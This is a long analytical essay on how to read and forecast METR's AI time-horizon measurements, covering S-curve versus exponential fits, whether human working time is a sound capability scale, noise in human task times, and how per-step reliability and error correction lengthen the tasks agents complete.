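| 56 | 204 | 250 | 256 |
| 70 | 506 | 929 | 1,024 |
| 84 | 804 | 2,906 | 4,096 |

After three and a half years, the two S-curves are still within 6% of each other, even though one ceiling is ten times as high as the other. METR's estimates for recent models are far too imprecise to reveal a difference that small.

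Suppose the earlier points fit all three curves and a forecaster uses the measurement at month 56 to choose among them. A reading of 204 minutes implies a ceiling of 1,000 minutes, 250 implies a ceiling of 10,000, and 256 implies no ceiling. The ceiling is even less certain if the forecaster also has to estimate the initial growth rate from the data.

Epoch AI tests curves more fairly by comparing how well they predict data left out of the fit. This helps rule out curves that fit old data only because they have many parameters. But before the inflection point, S-curves with very different ceilings also make nearly the same predictions for the next few models.

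### When one S-curve follows another

AI progress may continue even if each method of improving AI levels off, because new methods can replace old ones. The usual example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The trend lasted for decades because chip makers kept replacing manufacturing methods that were nearing their limits. Ge and colleagues accept that AI progress could continue in this way, but they stress that another breakthrough as large as reasoning is not guaranteed.

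How often breakthroughs must come depends on how much each one adds. If each new method raises the ceiling tenfold, one a year is enough to sustain tenfold annual growth, which is roughly METR's latest rate. If they come every two years, growth falls to 3.2-fold a year, close to the rate in METR's 2025 paper. Smaller improvements can also sustain tenfold growth, but if each raises the ceiling only threefold, labs need a new one about every six months.

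Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a series of this kind that ended. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engines, from propellers to ramjets, and stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody was willing to pay for the next generation. New AI methods also need someone with enough reason to develop them, and AI companies currently have strong commercial reasons to do so. Larger research budgets would let them try more ideas, which would continue the input-driven growth described in the previous section. AI systems that do research might also find new methods themselves, and that growth would be compounding.

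Reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, may already be nearing the end of its easiest growth. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026 that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable part of compute spending. If a lab's total compute grows fourfold in a year and the share for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50%, compute for reinforcement learning grows 200-fold. If total compute grows fourfold again the next year, compute for reinforcement learning can grow at most eightfold, even if it takes the entire budget. This is a better reason to expect a slowdown than the shape of a curve, because it identifies a specific limit on growth. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet, but the forecast also covers 2027.

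Astral Codex Ten also lists people who predicted a levelling-off too early. UN forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to stabilize, and energy forecasters repeatedly expected growth in solar power to stall. These are hand-picked failures, so they don't show how often such predictions fail.

Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law for someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend. This rule of thumb says that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. If AI's rapid progress began seven years ago, its chance of lasting another s years is 7/(7 + s) under the article's assumptions. That gives a 22% chance of ending within two years and a 50% chance of ending within seven. These estimates depend heavily on the start date. If we count only the faster growth since 2024, which has lasted about two years, the chance that it ends within two more years is 50%.

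### Real ceilings and full benchmarks

Data comes closest to a real ceiling of the limits people propose. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss, a bigger model shrinks only one of the three terms. If a lab has no more training text, its loss can't fall below the sum of the other two, E + B/D^β, however large the model gets. Labs can escape this limit if they can generate useful new data. Astral Codex Ten notes that researchers have kept finding ways to do so, but nobody knows how long they can continue.

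Money would limit growth even if data didn't. If Anthropic's spending on compute kept growing fourfold a year, in three years it would reach about $2.5 trillion a year, several times what any company now earns in revenue. Spending would have to grow more slowly well before then. Electricity also limits growth, because a lab can only run as many chips as it can power.

However, a limit on compute need not produce an S-curve. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if compute stops growing, A^β grows linearly over time, where A is the gain from better algorithms. The horizon then keeps growing without a ceiling, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The horizon would level off only if something else also happened, such as better algorithms no longer lengthening it.

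Benchmark scores can also level off while AI capability keeps rising. Scores can't go above 100%, so they follow an S-curve even if capability rises steadily. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose by 0.55 units a year. Under their formula, the best score on a benchmark with a slope of 2 would go from 10% to 90% in four years and then barely rise, even though capability kept rising at the same rate.

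METR's time horizon has no upper limit, so in principle it avoids this problem, but measuring it requires tasks that the best models still fail. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 set take people 16 hours or longer. When a model passes almost every long task, METR can no longer use the data to determine the task length at which the model's success rate would fall to 50%. A real plateau beyond the length of those tasks would therefore be as hard to detect as continued growth.

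## Whether human working time is a sound scale for AI capability

The four views disagree about the shape of a growth curve, and that shape depends on the units of the vertical axis. AI progress since 2019 looks exponential when measured in hours of human work, but the same models improve linearly or even seem to be slowing down when measured in other reasonable units.

### Different curves for the same models

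Suppose four models are equally spaced on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, from GPT-4 at 1.60 to GPT-5 at 2.65, with two imaginary models in between. The paper's formulas convert each score into a time horizon and predict the model's performance on any benchmark. The table uses an easy benchmark with difficulty 1 and a hard one with difficulty 4, both with slope 2.

| Model | Index score | Time horizon | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
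|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 77% | 0.8% |
| Imaginary model 1 | 1.95 | 14 minutes | 87% | 1.6% |
| Imaginary model 2 | 2.30 | 50 minutes | 93% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours | 96% | 6.3% |

If a lab released these models at equal intervals, the index would rise in a straight line and the time horizon would grow 3.6-fold with each release. Progress would seem to be fading on the easy benchmark, while scores on the hard one would double with each release.

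The choice of measure also affects whether progress seems to have sped up. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. It found none on a version of WeirdML in which models have no external tools. Labs have not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of work, but there is also too little early data to rule out an acceleration there.

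Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that nobody can settle such questions without an interval scale. On an interval scale, one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, just as one more degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. We can usually tell from benchmark scores which of two models is better, but not by how much. For example, if the task is to make scientific breakthroughs, going from never succeeding to succeeding 1% of the time may matter more than any later gain.

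Item-response theory seems to solve this problem, because it puts models and tests on one numerical scale. But its scale is partly a convention too. Suppose we relabel every model's capability C as C′ = e^C and every benchmark's difficulty D as D′ = e^D. The predicted score σ(α(C − D)) then becomes

C′^α / (C′^α + D′^α)

This formula makes exactly the same predictions as the original for every model on every benchmark. But it puts GPT-4's capability at 5.0 and GPT-5's at 14.2, and capability that grew linearly under the original formula grows exponentially under this one. Since both formulas fit any set of test results equally well, we can't find out which one is right by doing more testing.

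### What human time adds

Human working time gives the scale a unit from outside the tests. METR proposed it because the practical meaning of benchmark scores was unclear, and most people have a better sense of two hours' work than of 2.65 index units. Nguyen and Fithian compare the idea to the Lexile Framework, an older system that links reading ability to an outside measure. The Epoch index isn't tied to an outside measure, which lets it combine many kinds of benchmark but makes its scores harder to interpret.

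Hours also have a natural zero, so it makes sense to say that one task takes twice as long as another. "The time horizon doubled" is therefore a factual claim about hours, but it doesn't establish that every doubling is an equal step in capability.

METR's formula gives one sense in which the steps could be equal. It implies that a model's odds of completing a task are

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

where h is the model's horizon and t is the task's human time. If β stays the same, doubling h multiplies the odds on every task by 2^β, whether the horizon rose from two minutes to four or from two days to four. With GPT-5's β of 0.815, the odds rise by a factor of 1.76 each time. This works only if each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount.

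Equal steps in this sense may not be equally useful. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, points out that doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work people can hand over. Even if an AI needs help half as often, its remaining failures may be more complicated and take longer to fix.

To be a sound scale, human time also has to predict which tasks are hard for AI. METR found that it predicts AI success very well on software tasks but poorly on questions about videos. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes, and Kwa still doesn't know why the correlation is missing.

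### How Nguyen and Fithian tested the scale

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, checked in October 2026 whether equal doublings really are equal steps. They used METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and compared three statistical models. The baseline was

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Each AI has its own ability, α, but all share the slope β, whereas METR's usual method gives every AI its own slope. Nguyen and Fithian chose the shared slope because it predicted unseen results better on 11 of their 12 accuracy measures, which made it a harder baseline to beat.

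Their first alternative replaces log₂ t with f(log₂ t):

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − βf(log₂ t)

Here f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a spline, a smooth curve made by joining several simpler ones, and it can rise steeply or gently but can't fall. METR had tried splines before without much success, probably because it fitted a separate one for each AI. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a single f for all 26 AIs, so they could use much more data to estimate it.

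Their second alternative is a full item-response model, which allows two tasks with the same human time to differ in difficulty. A task's difficulty is f(log₂ t), where t is the human time, plus one adjustment for its family of similar tasks and another for the task itself. The statisticians fit f, the adjustments and the AIs' abilities together.

The item-response model also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs of the same AI on the same task to have similar results. If runs were independent, an AI would pass every run or fail every run on about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure was 83%. Eight such runs therefore provide much less information than eight independent tests, so the model gives them less weight.

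Nguyen and Fithian compared the models using cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fit. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. They kept each family within a single group so that a model couldn't do well just because it had been fitted to an almost identical task. Both alternatives beat the baseline on all 12 measures.

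The fitted f was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that doubling human time adds one unit of difficulty outside the flat range and a fifth of a unit inside it. Going from tasks that take people 3 minutes to tasks that take 30 would then require 0.7 more units of ability, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours would require 3.3. An AI developer whose models gain one unit every six months would make the first increase in 4 months and the second in 20.

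The first increase would also make less practical difference. With GPT-5's slope, an AI with a 30-minute horizon should complete 87% of 3-minute tasks, compared with 50% for an AI with a 3-minute horizon. In the hypothetical flat range, the AI with the 30-minute horizon would complete only 59%.

### What the flat range changes

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, and their formulas don't use release dates. They also assume, for the sake of their analysis, that METR's tasks are representative, that human time is meaningful and well measured, and that one number is enough to describe an AI's ability.

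The correction mostly affects AIs from around GPT-4's time, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these AIs fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest AIs, all three models give nearly the same results.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each AI's ability, α, without converting it into time. After they rescaled these abilities to fit METR's chart, the points almost matched METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). The published horizons were closer to these abilities than to the corrected horizons.

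This is probably because METR's formula estimates each horizon from results on tasks of every length, so a flat range in the middle has little influence. In effect, METR's chart plots ability and labels it in hours. Some labels between 2 and 30 minutes are misleading, but the points are at roughly the right heights for ability. METR's published horizons don't jump much when AIs pass through the flat range, so it explains less of the faster growth since 2024 than it first seems to.

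This is fairly good evidence that doublings on METR's chart have so far been equal steps in the odds of success. Ability still isn't an absolute scale, because we could relabel α exponentially, as we did with the Epoch index.

### How accurate the human times are

Nguyen and Fithian's analysis takes METR's human times as given, but 29% of them (about 66 of 228) are estimates. Estimates are much more common for tasks that take eight hours or more, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 such tasks in its January 2026 set.

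In a research note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry worked out how noisy human completion times and estimates of task length are. About 80% of individual human completion times were within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4. A task estimated at 16 hours could therefore easily have a true length of 4 hours or 64.

Averaging reduces the error in measured times, but not in a single expert's estimate. Barry's figures imply that if four people succeed at a task, the geometric mean of their times has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.6 or 1.7 of the true length.

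Barry could check an estimate only if someone had later completed the task under timed conditions. That excludes tasks that nobody finished or that METR never asked anyone to attempt, including most of the long ones. The estimates for those tasks could be off by more than a factor of 4.

The measured times also depend on whom METR timed and how it combined the results. Kwa notes that top engineers, such as those at AI labs, would be faster than the professionals METR timed. Using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would raise the time estimates by about 25% on average. METR also leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But an attempt abandoned after ten hours is still some evidence that the task is long.

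The tools people use can also change the scale. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that METR let people use language models on its machine-learning research problems, whereas WeirdML's estimates are for researchers working without AI. AI help makes people faster, which shortens the measured length of the tasks and lowers every model's time horizon. If METR timed new people each year with the latest AI tools, the measured length of the same tasks would keep falling.

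### Why random errors don't simply cancel out

Random errors in task length probably don't cancel out at the top of the range. A task can be among the longest in the set because it really is long or because someone overestimated its length, so the longest recorded times tend to be too high. This makes the horizons of models that can do those tasks too long.

Barry tried two ways to correct for this. The first, treating every task longer than eight hours as if it took exactly eight, lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

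The second was SIMEX, a method that adds more noise to the data, records how the results change, and extends that trend backwards to estimate the results without noise. It lowered the estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The estimates for models before Claude Opus 4.5 changed very little.

SIMEX depends on extrapolation, and the results varied a lot. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contained, the horizon sometimes didn't change and sometimes rose by 150%. Barry therefore couldn't rule out any correction from no change to a 60% reduction.

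### Why the newest models are hardest to measure

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of about 12, or 3.6 doublings. Even if horizons double every 110 days, as in METR's November release, that range equals 13 months of progress.

METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws random task families, tasks and runs from its data, fits a new curve to each sample, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. This captures the uncertainty from having a small set of tasks, but it treats every human working time as exact.

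The interval was so wide mainly because Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly saturated the tasks. Cotra reports that it at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and reliably solved four of them. METR (2026) acknowledges in a progress report that most of the tasks used in the original calculation took people eight hours or less.

More long tasks would narrow the intervals, but models have improved so quickly that the added tasks soon stop being long enough. The long tasks that METR added in January 2026 lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. A month later, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its estimated horizon.

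When long tasks are scarce, results on very short ones also have a large influence on the estimated 50% horizon. METR's curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail an easy task. If the model fails a task on which the curve gives it a 99.9% chance of success, the statistical penalty is ten times as large as for failing a task with a 50% chance. Fitting a shallower curve reduces these penalties, but it also stretches the curve further into long tasks and raises the 50% horizon.

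Barry showed this by changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

Until March 2026, METR's software made the problem worse by penalizing steep curves, which raised recent models' 50% horizons. Removing the penalty lowered those horizons by up to 20%.

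The mix of tasks can matter even more. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including all five of its eight-hour machine-learning research problems. When Barry used only the private tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, almost entirely because this excluded those research problems. Claude Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of them, which its predecessor had never solved.

Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised the research problems. Claude Opus 4.6 seems especially good at optimising programs or models, so a handful of such problems raised its time horizon by almost five hours.

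| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Perfect results on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Correction for noisy human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

All these results are inside the original interval, though the last one is only just inside. Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of statistical method. Most reasonable changes lowered recent models' 50% horizons, so the standard figure may well be too high.

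Comparisons between models are a little more reliable because using the same tasks tends to bias every model's horizon in the same direction. But Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model's horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### Which errors change the growth rate

The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on 29 November 2026, found that doubling times were stable to within 10%, even though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

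An error that grows with task length changes the slope of the trend, unlike one that affects all tasks equally. According to Kwa, METR economist Tom Cunningham raised the possibility that if METR misjudged how long people take on the long tasks, most of which lack measured times, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

As a rough test, suppose such an error doubled Claude Opus 4.5's measured horizon but didn't affect earlier models' horizons. Opus 4.5's true horizon would then be 2 hours 40 minutes instead of 5 hours 20 minutes. The next table shows the doubling time recalculated from the first and last model in each period.

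| Period | Published horizons | Claude Opus 4.5's horizon halved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.1 months | 6.6 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 months | 6.4 months |

The long-run growth rate barely changes, but the acceleration in 2025 almost disappears. This doesn't mean that METR made such an error, but it does mean that people can be confident in the average growth since 2019 and still be quite unsure about the past two years. Those years matter most to the debate over whether AI progress speeds up further progress.

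METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. This would have the opposite effect. If the people who did the longest tasks were twice as fast as those who did the shortest, the true range of task lengths would be one doubling wider than the recorded range. For a recorded range of a factor of 10,000, that means 14.3 doublings instead of 13.3, so the true doubling time would be about 7% shorter than the measured one.

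The same error would matter more over a short period. The time horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a work week for GPT-6 Astra in about 19 months, which is 5.3 doublings, or one every 3.6 months. One extra doubling would shorten that to one every 3 months. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

Even if human times were known exactly, the future shape of the curve would remain uncertain. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used an item-response model to fit four plausible growth curves to METR's January data. All four fitted about equally well and were similar over the past, but their predictions differed widely.

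### Tasks longer than a working week

METR's November 2026 release extended the scale to much longer tasks, but it relies more on estimates. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in its title that AI capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

If the new estimates are about as accurate as the old ones, many will be wrong by a factor of 2 or more. Errors in different directions partly cancel out, but the experts could all tend to guess too high, or all too low. If they overestimated all the long tasks by a factor of 4, GPT-6 Astra's horizon could be as short as 10 hours instead of 40. At the November growth rate, that error equals about seven months of progress.

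METR also added open-ended tasks for which human time seems a less natural measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. A design may be useless because it reflects poor judgment, which is hard to express in hours.

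Human working time, even if measured perfectly, may be a poor guide to the difficulty of very long projects. Cotra argues that an hour of debugging is hard to divide among several people because each step depends on the one before. A month-long software project is often easier to divide. For example, one person might build an online shop's checkout while another builds its inventory system.

Suppose a project takes one person 160 hours, but four people can finish it in a little over a week by dividing it into parts of about 40 hours each. An AI that can do 40-hour tasks might complete the whole project by giving each part to a separate copy of itself. Its time horizon would quadruple, though the only new skill it needed was managing the parts.

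Cunningham has therefore suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take. On that scale, the project would be only slightly harder than each of its parts. Cotra doubts that every project can be split this neatly, because people also need to understand how the parts fit together. Dividing a six-month project into completely separate parts might itself take two months.

If Cotra is right, Nguyen and Fithian's f could become flat again for tasks longer than a week. Horizons would then grow faster than exponentially even if ability kept rising at a constant rate, much as the AI Futures Project assumes.

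But f could also become steeper. Kwa points out that METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long work requires collaboration with other people. If collaboration is especially hard for AI, horizons could grow more slowly even if ability kept improving at the same rate. In the AI Futures Model, changing the assumption about how much harder or easier each successive doubling of the horizon becomes can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. Kwa wrote in January 2026 that METR had little data on how this difficulty changes.

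## How small gains in reliability become large gains in task length

Time horizons can grow exponentially even if nothing feeds on itself, because a long task consists of many steps and an agent may have to get all of them right. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and can't repair mistakes. Its chance of completing n steps is then p^n. Setting this equal to a target success rate s gives the longest task it completes at that rate:

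n = ln s / ln p

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. An agent that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing 693. The two agents differ by less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but the second can do tasks ten times as long.

When the error rate e = 1 − p is small, n is about 0.69/e for s = 50%, so halving the error rate doubles the task length. If the error rate halves every seven months, task length doubles every seven months, as METR's time horizon did from 2019 to 2025.

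| Steps completed half the time | Success per step | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98.62% | |
| 100 | 99.31% | 0.69 |
| 200 | 99.65% | 0.34 |
| 400 | 99.83% | 0.17 |
| 800 | 99.91% | 0.09 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that progress can seem to slow on short tests while models complete ever longer tasks. The paper says that gains in accuracy "compound", meaning that success rates multiply across the steps of a task, not that each model helps to build the next.

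An earlier forum post, *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks*, made a similar argument. A commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that task length would grow faster than linearly even if accuracy per step rose linearly. For example, if accuracy rose by one percentage point a year from 95% to 99%, task length would go from 14 steps to 17, 23, 34 and 69.

The formula doesn't explain why the error rate falls. Labs might lower it by buying more compute. In that case, halving the error rate would take 4.6 times as much effective compute, which is what Whitfill and colleagues estimate it takes to double the horizon. If research done by AI lowers it instead, there is a feedback loop, but the horizon curve looks the same.

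### Models that trip over their own mistakes

To test whether error rates stay constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model is given one word and has to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn, which is too high for a model that was nearly perfect on the first turn. Its accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

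Accuracy might have fallen in later turns because the conversation had become too long, or because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another. Sinha and colleagues tested these explanations by rewriting the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measuring its accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of mistakes rose, and making models larger didn't fix this.

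Earlier mistakes did not affect Qwen3's reasoning models, even when every previous answer was wrong. Hiding older turns also helped ordinary models, but only because the task requires just the latest total. Asking models to recheck their totals worked less well because they sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

In a second test, the model received many words at once and had to add up their numbers. The table shows the most steps each model could do with at least 80% accuracy, alongside METR's 50% horizons as listed in *tdko's Shortform*. The error rates are calculated with the constant-error formula.

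| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step | METR's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 | 137 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 | 68 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 | 110 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 | 39 minutes |

All four would score above 99.8% on single steps. But the number of steps varies 18-fold and the METR horizons only 3.5-fold, so METR must be measuring more than reliable execution. Sinha and colleagues accept that reliable execution is necessary but not sufficient for real work, where agents also have to decide what to do.

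In this test, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably do more than six steps without reasoning, while R1, a reasoning model from the same developer, managed more than 100. A new training method can therefore suddenly lengthen the tasks that models can complete, which may help explain why horizons grew faster from 2024.

The evidence from more realistic agent tasks is mixed. Sinha and colleagues judged that 20% to 48% of annotated failures on three agent benchmarks resembled the pattern of repeating earlier mistakes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that one model, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, below the 33% expected from a constant error rate. However, the average across all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, which is above the roughly one third expected from a constant error rate.

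### The half-life of an AI agent

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied the constant-error idea to METR's data, measuring task length in minutes of human work instead of steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute, it has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, equal to its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

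The 80% horizon should then be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5), and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. In this model, halving the failure rate doubles both the 50% and 80% horizons, which explains why METR found almost the same doubling time for the two.

Under the model, GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. METR measured 25 minutes, which is 0.18 times the 50% horizon. This result alone doesn't refute the model, since the confidence interval for the 80% horizon runs from 8 to 65 minutes, but the ratios for other AI systems are also lower than the model predicts.

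| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.25 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 0.10 |

Some of the gap comes from the measurements. Barry's corrections in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) imply that allowing for noise in the human task times would raise Claude Opus 4.6's ratio to about 0.17. If the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its ratio would be above 0.2.

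### Do failure rates fall during a task?

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to model how machines fail:

success rate = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here t is the task's human time and λ sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows the effect on tasks shorter and longer than the 50% horizon.

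| Task length | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Eight times the 50% horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Ord gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026 because of these results. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord notes that κ hardly changed as models improved, and that progress came from λ. Doubling λ doubles the horizon at every success rate. Reliability has an even stronger effect on task length when the failure rate falls during a task. With κ at 0.6, halving the failure rate at every moment makes the horizon 3.2 times as long, compared with twice as long if the rate were constant.

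The Weibull curve doesn't clearly fit better than METR's logistic curve. Hamilton compared the two curves on 14 models, and each fit better for 7. They differ mainly at very high reliability, where the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is about a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's.

Hamilton suggests that people have a lower κ because they are better at correcting errors. Ord had noticed in 2025 that people's success rate falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. People succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant failure rate would give about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded on more than 20%. However, Ord pointed out that combining results from people of different ability would also produce this pattern.

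Mixing tasks of different difficulty has the same effect. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on the hard half of tasks and 20 hours on the easy half, with a constant failure rate within each task. Its average success rate is 80% on 41-minute tasks and 50% on tasks of 3 hours 14 minutes, so its 80% horizon is 0.21 times its 50% horizon. The failure rate seems to fall with length only because most successes on long tasks come from the easy half. At its 50% horizon, the agent completes 89% of the easy tasks and 11% of the hard ones. METR's results for GPT-5 look similar. On about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 either succeeded in every run or failed in every run.

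*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such a mixture can reproduce any METR curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. GPT-5's ratio is 0.18, so its curve is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

Repeated runs can help to tell these apart. If the failure rate is constant within a task, succeeding four times in a row is as likely as succeeding once on a task four times as long. This is true for both easy and hard tasks, so the normal horizon should be four times as long as the horizon for four successes. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, which found that it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times as long. Under Zhao's model, this corresponds to a κ of about 1.6 within tasks, so agents become *more* likely to fail as a task goes on.

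That conclusion assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption in four experiments by asking two open reasoning models to do either a certain number of steps or twice as many. The models were less accurate on the shared steps in the longer version every time. Long tasks may therefore be harder from the start, and METR's data can't distinguish this from a failure rate that rises later in the task. So the low ratio of 80% to 50% horizons is good evidence that tasks differ in difficulty, but it only weakly supports the claim that agents recover from errors.

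Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, which also makes the 80% horizons uncertain. Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but at 0.8 minutes for randomly chosen tasks. Barry replied that his own similar model gave recent AIs 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's estimates.

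### Longer tasks through error correction

Correcting errors can let the same model complete far longer tasks. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues showed this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), using the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes just over a million moves.

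Their system asks for one move at a time and shows the model only what that move requires, so old mistakes can't mislead it. It collects answers until one leads every other by k votes, and throws out answers with warning signs such as a faulty format. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote is right with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For a model with 99% accuracy, each extra vote of lead makes the task about 99 times as long.

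| Required lead | Error rate per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | 69 |
| 2 votes | 1 in 9,800 | 6,800 |
| 3 votes | 1 in 970,000 | 670,000 |
| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 67 million |

An accurate model usually reaches the required lead in about k answers, so the cost rises only in proportion to k. The system completed the whole puzzle without an error, using relatively small models that don't write out their reasoning.

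Few real tasks suit voting this well. The researchers had already divided the puzzle into steps, and voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. Sinha and colleagues tried majority voting on their running totals, and it helped only slightly. Voting on steps also can't make a project succeed if its plan is wrong.

Where voting works, it also makes task length grow faster. With a lead of three votes, halving the model's error rate lets it complete tasks eight times as long, so if the error rate halved every seven months, task length would double every 2.3 months. If developers also kept raising the required lead, the doubling time would keep shrinking.

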